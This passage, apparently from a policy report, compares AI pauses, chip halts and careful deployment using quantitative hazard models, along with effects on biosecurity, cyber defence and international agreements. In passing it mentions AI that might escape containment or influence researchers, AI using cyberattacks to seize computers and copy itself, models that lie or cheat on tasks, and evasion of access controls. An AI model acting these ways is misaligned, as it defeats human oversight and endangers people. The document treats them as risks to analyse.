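Below 57% of the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve its hazard nearly six times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, or about 17 months in total. The deadline leaves 30 months, which isn't enough if research is much less than 57% as productive. (The two 57s are a coincidence.)

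Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value they would have had from AI services. The loss is this small only because services grow so much later on. For the first 30 months customers get nothing, and few companies could survive that without public money. If regulators can be sure that research is as productive as the fitted value implies, the company can instead study safety for 7.5 months and then keep about 39% of its compute for customers. Customers then lose 4.1% of five-year value, and the risk is again 8%.

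The required research productivity is the same whether or not the 75% figure is right. Gan repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, lowering the ceiling in proportion each time, and gets the same thresholds of 57% and 69%. The requirement rises if early knowledge stops working on later models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end of takeoff, the main policy needs research to be 7% more productive than the fitted value.

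### Using the compute during a pause

A year of delay can produce very different results depending on what the company does with its chips. The table gives the risk of catastrophe under four of Gan's policies, each delaying AI by up to a year. Gan adjusts the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75% risk.

| Policy | Research as productive as the fitted value | A quarter as productive | Research achieves nothing |
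|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| No pause, but capability research gets 8% of compute and safety gets 25% | 16% | 60% | 80% |
| AI research may use only models from 21 months earlier | 68% | 87% | 92% |

If research is as productive as the fitted value implies, a pause that moves research compute to safety removes more than four times as much risk as one that gives all the compute to customers. The AI Futures Project suggests the customer-only pause as a stopgap because it is easy to enforce, and these results support replacing it quickly.

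More safety research can also lower the risk without any delay. Gan found in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that moving compute from customers to safety, without slowing capability research, could lower the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it started lower. This is a point in favour of fast but careful deployment, provided that companies actually give up the revenue from that compute.

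The last column shows how the risk changes when people slow down but learn nothing. The two policies that slow research without stopping it raise the risk, because the company spends more time with dangerous models, but the two pauses surprisingly lower it.

### When a pause that teaches nothing helps

The pauses lower the risk because compute keeps growing in the meantime. Suppose a company stops for 12 months at the start of takeoff and learns nothing. Its compute quadruples, which doubles the speed of its research. When it resumes, it completes the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18, so it spends less time with each dangerous model.

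In Gan's example, the wait adds only 0.028 to the total hazard because the first model is fairly safe, and faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. The risk of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%. The benefit shrinks as the pause starts later, because the company waits with a more dangerous model. Pauses that start after about month 12.8 have no benefit, and one that starts at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 percentage points.

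If compute doesn't grow, the company has nothing to catch up with, and a pause in which it learns nothing only adds exposure to risk. The 12-month pause at the start would then raise the risk from 75% to just under 76%.

A compute overhang lowers the risk in this model, although it is usually cited as an argument against pausing. This result assumes that early models are much safer than later ones. If state hazard were the same throughout, the pause would make the whole period longer and therefore more dangerous. The result also assumes that step risk depends only on how far capability advances, not how fast.

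The second assumption is doubtful. A company that moves twice as fast has half as much time to test each model and notice when something is wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if hazard rises more than in proportion to the speed of experimentation, faster progress increases the total step risk. For example, if monthly step hazard rose with the square of the speed and everything else in Gan's example stayed the same, the early pause would raise the risk to about 78% instead of lowering it to 70%. The surprising result is therefore a poor reason to let chips pile up during a pause.

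Gan's equations can be used to roughly estimate the effect of a halt on chips alone, though Gan doesn't model that case. If compute stops growing when the automated coder arrives, and the company keeps dividing compute in the same way, the takeoff lasts about 32 months instead of 18. The second half of the progress, which carries most of the danger, takes more than seven months instead of three. If safety research is as productive as the fitted value, the risk falls from 75% to about 63%. If safety research achieves nothing, the risk rises to about 91%. The halt leaves the risk unchanged when safety research is about 60% as productive as the fitted value.

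So the benefit of a chip halt during takeoff depends on how productive safety research is. METR found that Anthropic's low risk in July 2026 came mainly from limited capability, which doesn't suggest that safety research has been very productive so far. But this calculation assumes the company keeps spending only 5% of its compute on safety, and a halt would reduce risk much more if governments made it spend more.

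### Pausing early or late

The net benefit of a month's delay is the future hazard it removes minus the hazard people face while they wait. At the start of takeoff in Gan's example, a month of delay at the usual level of safety research removes 0.119 of future hazard and adds 0.002. As takeoff proceeds, a month of delay removes less hazard and adds more. After month 15.9 of 18, another month of delay increases the total risk.

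Bostrom advises pausing late, but for a different case, in which researchers study AGI under controlled conditions before they deploy it. In Gan's model, the company keeps using its strongest AI throughout the pause, and near the end, that use alone carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month. A late pause would be much safer if the company could lock that AI away, serve customers with an older one, and be sure that the locked-away AI couldn't escape or influence the researchers.

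A more basic argument for pausing late is that research done before the relevant systems exist may transfer poorly to them. Amodei makes an extreme version of this argument when he compares early alignment work to learning psychology from bacteria. The AI Futures Project argues that time is more valuable late in takeoff because smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance, and because rushing is more dangerous at that stage.

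Gan tests this argument with a 12-month pause in which research compute moves to safety. The table shows the results under different assumptions about how productive safety research becomes by the end of takeoff and how much early knowledge still applies to the final model.

| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge that still works | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
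|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A later pause is clearly better only when both conditions hold, and even then it lowers the risk by three more percentage points. Poor transfer matters more than timing, since losing half the early knowledge roughly doubles the remaining risk. With a slower takeoff of 36 months, the best start in the last row moves to month 26, so the case for waiting is stronger if the most dangerous period is longer.

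These results are only weak evidence for a halt today. Gan's earliest pause begins with an AI that can do all of a company's coding. If what researchers learn at that point loses half its value by the end of takeoff, what they learn from 2026 models would presumably lose more.

Waiting for the best moment also has practical dangers. The AI Futures Project notes that the government might change its mind before then. Companies may also be well past the automated coder by the time everyone agrees it has arrived. Starting early sets a precedent and gives officials practice, though most of the added time comes before the automated coder rather than during the takeoff. The project's members are confident that aggressive slowing would be good from about the automated coder onwards. They disagree about whether to begin it today, with views ranging from clearly good to neutral or weakly good, but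 they all want to try a moderate version immediately.

### The case for decades

Scher and colleagues at MIRI think a delay of a year or two would be far too short. They want to stop AI progress for as long as it takes to solve the critical alignment problems, potentially for decades. Nobody can read an AI's goals in its internal numbers or edit those numbers to give it a particular goal. Companies also haven't solved much easier problems: users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models sometimes lie or cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts. The hardest problems may appear only once AI is so capable that people can't recover from a failure.

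On this view, the productivity of today's safety research is close to zero, at least for the problems that matter most. Under the hazard formula, lowering the risk from 75% to 1% means cutting the total hazard about 138-fold, or roughly seven halvings. At Gan's fitted productivity of eight months per halving, with no extra compute for safety, that takes just under five years. If each halving takes five years instead, the same reduction takes more than 35 years.

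MIRI's argument is consistent, but if current research achieves almost nothing, more years of it won't help much, so people would have to use the time differently. Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to make human researchers more intelligent, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade. Running detailed copies of human brains on computers might be faster. Carlsmith thinks this is still far off, though he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large increase in effort could make a big difference.

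Carlsmith prefers to use the time for alignment research done largely by AI, as in Plan A. This requires AIs capable enough to help and safe enough to trust, and if a halt began too early, AIs would not yet be capable enough.

A decades-long halt is risky if it begins late, because people would live with dangerous AI for decades. If safety research halves the hazard every five years, halting AI when the hazard is 0.5% a month adds about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe over 35 years. To keep the added chance below 1%, the starting hazard would have to be about 0.01% a month. People who think alignment needs decades therefore have good reason to want a halt soon, while the strongest AI in use is still fairly harmless. People who expect to solve alignment in a year or two can wait for better research assistants, but they may find out too late that it takes longer.

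## Effects on the timing of other technologies

A decades-long halt on AI would also change what else people have invented by the time superintelligence arrives. The order of these inventions matters because some technologies create dangers that others can remove. After a halt, people might have better vaccines, longer lives and smarter researchers, but also cheap ways to make new pathogens. With fast deployment, superintelligence would arrive in a world much like today's.

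### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called for "differential technological development": slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He thought governments could rarely stop a very profitable technology, but they could influence how soon it arrived and what arrived before it. In biology, for example, they could fund vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying the spread of weapons.

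Bostrom was pessimistic mainly about banning technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. AI chips need some of the most complex factories ever built, so his argument does not rule out a hardware halt, though it is a reason not to try to ban algorithms.

However, the same essay favoured getting superintelligence early. Bostrom expected it to advise on policy and speed up defences against other dangers, and he thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence itself sooner or later. If waiting doesn't make AI safer, an early superintelligence adds no risk and ends other risks sooner. His 2026 paper drops that premise. In its models, safety research lowers the risk from AI every year. In 2002 he also saw a strong case for pursuing information technology as vigorously as possible, but by 2014 he thought faster hardware was probably bad on balance.

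The table gives the most likely effects of each policy on other technologies, assuming that a halt lasts a decade or more.

| Technology | Need for AI chips | Chip halt | Fast but careful deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Low | Slightly harder to make | Easier to make, sooner |
| Defences against pathogens | Low to moderate | Slower drug design, more time to build stockpiles | Faster drug design, less time to build stockpiles |
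| Cyber defence | Moderate | More time to fix flaws with existing models | Stronger models for both sides |
| Medicine and ageing research | Moderate | Slower discovery, but more of it before superintelligence | Faster discovery, with trials still taking years |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Moderate | Could arrive before superintelligence | Probably arrives after superintelligence |
| Whole brain emulation | Possibly very high | Slower, but gains time relative to AI | Probably arrives after superintelligence |
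| Human intelligence enhancement | Low | Gains time relative to AI | Probably too late to help |

### Engineered pathogens and defences

AI already helps biologists change viruses. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes a company that used AI models to redesign a virus's protein coat so it could cross from the blood into the brain. In mice, the virus delivered DNA to 94% of the brain's neurons. The company wanted to treat conditions such as Huntington's disease, and it used a harmless virus that couldn't copy itself. But someone could use similar methods to change which species or organ a dangerous virus infects.

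This kind of work is also getting easier. In 2022, about one in a thousand newly designed proteins worked, so one person could make little progress in a year. By 2025, about half worked. Kaelber thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses to target humans or evade drugs. He doesn't think the tools can invent a virus from scratch, and anyone making one would still need specialised laboratory supplies.

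Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved attempts to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat from Claude. It was more concerned that researchers linked to hostile states routinely evaded its access controls. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk that someone will develop a bioweapon, or would be within two to three years. None of this shows that anyone can make a pathogen that could kill everyone, but the danger is growing as AI improves.

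Neither policy does much to control the specialised tools for designing proteins and viruses. Kaelber expects slowing frontier models to do less against biological attacks than against cyberattacks, because chatbots aren't the main tools for that work. Specialised models are usually much smaller, so researchers could keep training them on existing chips during a halt. A halt would do more to limit general-purpose models that guide beginners through laboratory work, which matters because the surveyed experts considered help for less skilled attackers to be AI's chief threat.

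Extra time would also help people build physical defences. Stockpiling protective gear and setting up wastewater monitoring take years, even if AI can design a vaccine in a day. Kaelber expects AI biology to deliver cures before harms, unlike nuclear fission, which produced a bomb before it produced power plants. But a therapy for one person does little against a pandemic until factories can make billions of doses.

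Governments could also regulate the biological models directly. Developers often release them without basic safety assessments, and Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that research is moving faster than regulation. Such rules are compatible with either policy and would probably do more against engineered pathogens than a chip halt would.

### Cyber defence

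For much of 2026, AI seemed to help defenders more than attackers. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in a month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

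Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers were combining cheap open models with hacking software that others had written to test defences, and were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and at lower cost. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

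In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) relays one official's explanation that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that lets an AI agent change its computer systems might break something patients depend on, whereas an attacker whose agent fails can try again.

A chip halt could not remove the open models that attackers already have, but it would delay stronger ones, and defenders could use today's models to fix old flaws in the meantime. The aim of fast but careful deployment would be to give defenders stronger models first. This works only if they can install the fixes before their head start ends, and evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that many organisations need more time.

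Cyberattacks alone are unlikely to cause extinction. They matter more because someone could use them to steal a dangerous model, or an AI system could use them to take over computers and run more copies of itself.

### Medicine and ageing research

Drug designers would probably find fewer new treatments during a chip halt, but doctors could continue testing existing ones. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because most new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach the whole world. If global death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall, for example because of new bioweapons or a major war.

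An anti-ageing treatment would make people now alive more willing to wait for superintelligence. A halt might also delay that treatment, but it would probably delay superintelligence more.

### Nanotechnology and brain emulation

Molecular nanotechnology would use machines called assemblers to build objects atom by atom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom worried that someone could use an assembler to make tiny self-copying machines that destroy the biosphere, and that these machines might be much easier to build than a reliable defence. He wanted defences in place before many countries or groups could make such weapons.

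One of Bostrom's main reasons for wanting superintelligence before nanotechnology is that it could speed up work on defences against dangerous nanomachines. Suppose human researchers would need ten years after the first such machines appeared to develop a defence. AI that made research ten times faster would shorten that gap to one year. If the chance of catastrophe during the gap were 1% a year, the total risk would fall from about 10% to 1%. Bostrom thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

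Chemists and engineers could keep developing nanotechnology during a chip halt, although they would have less computing power for simulating molecules. A halt of a few years probably wouldn't change whether nanotechnology or advanced AI arrives first, but one lasting several decades might. Molecular assemblers could make computer chips without ASML's machines or TSMC's factories, which would remove the main practical advantage of controlling hardware.

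Bostrom made an exception for whole brain emulation, also called uploading, in which researchers scan a human brain in detail and run a working copy on a computer. If reaching superintelligence through emulated people would be safer than reaching it through AI, developing nanotechnology first could be worthwhile because it would make scanning much easier.

Nobody knows how much computing power a brain emulation would need. If it takes 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, about 1,000 H100s could run one brain, but if it takes 10<sup>22</sup>, that would require ten million, or two-thirds of all the AI chips that existed in early 2026. A halt could therefore seriously hinder the final stages. For now, researchers are limited more by scanning and by how little they understand about neurons, and a halt would give them more time to work on both before superintelligence arrived. One danger is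 that a partial understanding of the brain could help someone build brain-like AI before anyone could emulate a person.

### Human intelligence enhancement

Intelligence enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to use for alignment, depends mostly on genetics and laboratory work, so a chip halt would give it more time to advance relative to AI. *Existential Risks* also recommends enhancement, because it could help people deal with many kinds of danger.

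The main problem with genetic selection or editing is how long it takes. A child born in 2028 after either procedure would be 25 in 2053. In the worked example of a chip halt, dangerous AI arrives after 6 to 17 years, when those children would be too young to help. To give them time to grow up, governments would need to restrict algorithms as well or make the halt last much longer.

Enhancing adults would be faster, if it could be done. Intelligence depends on a very large number of genes, so doctors would have to edit many of them safely in a living brain. One obstacle is getting the editing tools into enough neurons. The virus coat that Kaelber describes is an advance on a similar problem. AI could therefore speed up enhancement too, and a chip halt might slow one of the technologies that supporters of the halt want to have first. Smarter researchers might also improve AI algorithms faster,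 unless they agreed not to.

### Background risk and the cost of waiting

For someone who cares only about extinction, the strongest reason to want superintelligence soon is that it might end most other extinction risks. Bostrom suggests that a well-aligned system could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. He also expects risks from technologies other than AI to rise. Each year of delay would then be another year without that protection.

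The harm from a year's delay depends on the background risk, the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite two very different estimates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) used the historical record and the survival of other mammal species to put the natural risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. Human-made dangers have no comparable record, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a well-known figure of 0.1% a year from the economist Nicholas Stern (2007). Stern chose it for discounting in climate economics, so it is closer to an assumption than a measurement.

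*Existential Risks* gives at least a 25% chance of an eventual existential disaster. Spread over two centuries, that would be about 0.14% a year, including the risk from AI.

Carlsmith's rule of thumb compares the AI risk removed directly with the background risk. More precisely, if superintelligence would remove all the background risk, a year's delay breaks even when

AI risk removed = background risk × (1 − AI risk)

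The last term is there because protection from other dangers is useful only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. The table gives the reduction in AI risk that would justify a one-year delay.

| Background risk per year | If AI risk is 10% | If AI risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (natural risks only) | 0.0001 points | 0.00006 points |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 0.09 points | 0.05 points |
| 0.14% (*Existential Risks*, over 200 years) | 0.13 points | 0.07 points |
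| 1% (ten times Stern's figure) | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

In the AI Futures Project's example, using about a year of spare time to limit AI risk lowers it by 35 percentage points, hundreds of times the reduction needed to justify the delay at Stern's figure. On the much more pessimistic assumption that AI risk starts at 10% and a year of safety research removes only a fiftieth of it, the reduction is 0.2 percentage points. That is still about twice what is needed at Stern's figure, but not enough if the background risk is 1%.

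But the background risk may not stay constant. Suppose engineered pathogens now carry a 0.05% yearly risk of extinction, and the risk doubles every two years. A ten-year delay would add a total risk of about 4.4%, most of it near the end. If a chip halt made the risk double only every four years, the total would be 1.3%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that controls on dangerous biology would make a long AI delay much safer.

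Fast deployment could reduce this exposure by reaching superintelligence sooner, but until then it would spread models that help attackers. Even a safe superintelligence would need time to put defences in place. If rival countries each had a superintelligence, the danger of war might not fall at all.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the most developed argument that faster progress can lower extinction risk. Their simplest model makes the yearly hazard depend only on the level of technology, A. The total hazard is then

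H = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here δ(A) is the yearly hazard at technology level A, and dA/dt is how fast technology advances through that level. If a dangerous period carries a 0.2% yearly hazard and lasts a century, the total risk is about 18%. Advancing twice as fast cuts the risk to about 10%. Speeding up helps only if technology eventually becomes safe enough for the total hazard to be finite.

A second version lets people give up some consumption for safety:

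yearly hazard = constant × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

People keep a share x of possible consumption and give up the rest for safety. The exponents determine how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to x. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

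Long-term survival in this model also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, meaning that each doubling adds less than the one before.

In the 2024 draft's example, the hazard is about 0.1% a year now, rises to a little under 0.2% around 2049 and then falls. Humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead in all technology raises that by only 0.7 percentage points. In the distant future, the hazard falls by about 0.4% of its value a year, so it would take more than 170 years to halve. The benefit of speed in this model is small and slow to arrive, whereas AI takeoff may last only a year or two. A delay that lowered AI risk by several percentage points would easily outweigh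 that benefit.

In the abstract of the latest version, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate that minimises risk "may easily be high", a stronger claim than that some growth is better than none. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) treats the paper as a general case against slowing down, but also quotes the caveat that the safest speed can be limited if faster experiments are disproportionately dangerous.

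AI may be an exception to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument against slowing down, partly because a chip halt slows some technologies much more than others. They say that supporting vaccines and discouraging tools for making pathogens, which is a form of differential technological development, may lower pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. But as AI does more of the world's research, a chip halt would slow science in general, and their argument would become more relevant.

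The model also relies on good policy. With optimal policy and the parameter values of the 2024 example, a brief acceleration can lower step risk unless the hazard rises faster than the fifth power of the speed. That threshold is high enough to allow fast progress, but it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as wastewater monitoring does for pandemics. The assumption fits AI less well because evaluators have to study each new model separately.

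Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that policy failures could reverse their result, and cite research arguing that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal. The response of companies competing to build superintelligence first is probably even further from optimal.

According to a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, another objection is that a 2020 version of the model assumed that consumption causes existential risk, when new technology is the more likely cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their revised model avoids this problem because its hazard rises with technology unless people do more for safety.

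### Growth against existential risk

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for a richer world. In his model, a planner chooses how long to use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

In a simple version of this choice, the planner should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

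For example, suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, and people now value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. The planner should stop when they value it at ten times a year's consumption. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%.

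*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern when extinction risk rises with consumption. If γ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

Longer lives can justify more risk than extra wealth can because they directly offset the chance of dying in a catastrophe, as *AI acceleration* explains in a summary of Jones's work. But accepting more risk in exchange for longer lives, the same trade Bostrom makes for people now alive, does not make extinction less likely.

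Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's model treats the danger as a pure step risk, so a temporary halt helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses and safety progress. Its results, after a correction to the code in 2025, include cases where pausing is the best choice.

### Weather, medicine and science during a chip halt

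Weather services, hospitals and universities use some of the same chips as AI companies. A production halt would leave their existing machines running, so forecasts and scans would continue. The losses would come later, as chips wore out and researchers went without further improvements.

AI weather forecasting could probably continue for years without new AI chips. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a forecasting model from 2023, on 32 chips in about four weeks, and a single chip can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Traditional forecasting simulates the atmosphere on supercomputers, some of which also use AI chips. These simulations often need more precise arithmetic than AI training does. Governments could therefore let factories make processors that are good at simulation and poor at training, though they would have to check that nobody could easily adapt them for training.

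Medical imaging would also lose relatively little at first. A model that detects tumours in scans is far smaller than a frontier language model, and a hospital can run it on one chip. Inference-only chips could also run it if governments approved the model. Training a better version would usually stay well below the limits in MIRI's draft agreement.

Researchers who need very large simulations or models, including those working on new drugs, materials and brain emulation, would lose more. They would also have to compete with AI companies for the remaining chips, and a university can't outbid a company that expects to earn billions from its models.

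Governments could reduce this harm by reserving chips for science and medicine. If these uses needed 1% of the early-2026 stock, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, replacing a fifth of them each year would take 30,000 new chips. That is a very small order for TSMC, but it is twice the number of chips that could go missing under Krueger's 99.9% standard, so inspectors would need to track these chips as carefully as any others.

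They would also need to decide which research qualifies. Some experts whom Bettelheim and Owens describe prefer AI tools with a specific scientific purpose, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, to agents that plan and act on their own. Favouring such tools would let some useful science continue without building more general AI. The biological danger would remain, because a tool that helps design a medicine may also help design a toxin.

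## What each policy needs from rivals

A hardware halt does little good if developers outside it build dangerous AI anyway. Fast but careful deployment has a similar weakness, because a developer that slows down at the most dangerous stage needs either a long lead or competitors who slow down too.

### What happens to the lead

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States is four to eight months ahead of China. It estimates that China would still need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. They currently use American algorithms and train their models on the output of American ones (distillation). The project therefore expects a purely American slowdown to gain at most a year or so, while an international one could gain years or decades.

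The true lead could be longer. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, who suspects that the gap is widening because American companies keep their strongest models private. His guess is informed, but a Chinese developer who wants more compute has some reason to stress the gap.

A halt on American hardware alone would still let researchers improve their methods. In the worked example, effective compute would grow threefold a year in the United States and 12-fold in a rival country that carried on as before. A six-month American lead would then last about 11 months, a four-month lead about 7 months, and an eight-month lead about 14 months.

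These figures assume that the rival can still get chips, which depends on what the United States stops. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the United States banned only new installations at home and let the chips go abroad, China's stock could grow at the world rate of 2.5-fold a year and reach 12.5 million in two years. A one-country halt would constrain China much more if the United States instead used its influence over Nvidia, TSMC and ASML to stop production, because China could then add only the chips its own factories made.

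A halt on chip production is also hard to reverse. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could safely slow down alone because it could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. That argument applies to a pause on training, since the chips would still be available. After a halt on production, factories would need time to make the missing chips. A country acting alone therefore has good reason to prefer a training pause, even though chips would accumulate in the meantime.

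If only one company stops buying chips, it achieves even less. While chips are scarce, its competitors will buy the ones it gives up, so the world's total compute hardly changes.

Some consider the lead less fragile. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China knows it is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, and that it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that safety rules affect the race so little that their net effect could be positive or negative. That seems right for safety tests that delay a company by a few weeks, but it doesn't apply to a halt of a year or more.

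### Slowing down late with a rival close behind

Bostrom's favoured pause uses up part of the leader's lead just before deployment, and fast deployment can shrink that lead before the pause begins. Each public release gives rivals more output to train on, and commercial success also attracts investment to competitors. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China could steal superhuman AI soon after they build it. If the companies slowed down and rapidly improved their security, the United States might even end up with a larger lead, but a race discourages that security work.

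In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a second country to his model of an 18-month takeoff. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. In the first column, the danger ends when one country completes its takeoff. In the second, the other country's takeoff continues and stays dangerous.

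| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first arrival | Danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Does AI research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Slows down to keep its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

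The last two policies would make the leader's AI safer if the leader had no rival, lowering the risk from 75% to 68% and 65%. With a rival, they raise the total risk in the first column because they slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, so the follower catches up when both countries have very dangerous AI. This is a serious problem for any plan to move quickly and then slow down alone at the last stage. A pause at the start works better, but it also uses up the whole lead.

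The leader can continue a small amount of capability research instead of stopping completely. In Gan's example, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, so the leader stays ahead if it keeps about 0.9% of its compute on capability research. If the leader puts only 0.5% of its compute into capability research and a quarter into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

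The second column suggests that even a careful leader can't do much about a careless follower unless the leader's own AI somehow ends the danger. Gan assumes this might happen through "a defensive intervention", which the model does not explain. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the 94% after a 12-month pause would fall to 47%. Sharing safety research with a rival could therefore help a great deal, even if the two countries agree on nothing else.

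### How long an agreement can last

If both countries paused for 24 months and kept doing safety research, the first-column risk would fall to 7%. It would still be 79% if the second country's takeoff remained dangerous. Each government could also gain by secretly breaking the pause, and the other would need time to notice and respond.

An agreement in Gan's model has to pass two tests. Inspectors must catch cheating often enough that it doesn't pay, and inspections must cost each country less than the agreement is worth to it. Both tests hold when

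ln[(B − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) ÷ cost of monitoring

Here m is the expected number of findings per month while a country is cheating, and w is the number of months its rival has to respond. B, C and R are the values of successful cheating, cooperation and an open race, which Gan sets at 3.2, 2.5 and 1. With a monitoring cost of 27, the left side is 0.383 ÷ w and the right side is 0.056, so the agreement can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

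The response time shrinks during the pause because compute keeps growing. Neither country's AI improves, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and reaches the frontier sooner. If compute doubles every six months, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. It falls below the 6.9-month limit at month 18.9. If compute doubles every three months, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

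Gan doesn't model a cap on chips, but the same equations give a rough answer. The table changes only compute growth and still assumes that both countries stop capability research.

| Growth of compute during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after 2 years | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 12 months | 6 months | Month 19 |
| Twofold a year | 13 months | 9 months | Month 42 |
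| 1.58-fold a year | 14 months | 11 months | Month 65 |
| None | 15 months | 15 months | No limit from compute |

A complete freeze on chips would stop growth in compute from shortening the catch-up time, and the milder production limit would slow that growth enough to allow a pause of more than five years. If compute doubled every year during Plan A's five-year pause, the agreement would fail this test about a year and a half before the pause was due to end. This is one of the best arguments for a hardware halt, but it works only if governments also restrict research, because better algorithms would shorten the catch-up time too.

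A country that halted alone and let its rival catch up in chips would give up response time as well as capability, which would make a later agreement harder to reach. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the two countries could never reach a stable agreement.

The exact months depend on invented values. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original limit from month 18.9 to at least month 31.8, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its AI programme, the limit falls to month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do equal amounts of safety research moves the limit to month 25.5, because the agreement is then worth more to them.

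Monitoring could be cheap. According to 80,000 Hours, the equipment for Plan A would add about 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work on site and question employees could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. However, the main drawback for a government may be letting a rival see its secrets, which Gan leaves out. *The Closing Window* warns that countries may refuse to open military data centres, and may stockpile chips if they expect a ban.

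Monitoring can also deter cheating without reliably preventing it. At month 0, the least monitoring that satisfies the formula would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter a government with the assumed preferences, but a government that cheated anyway would probably succeed.

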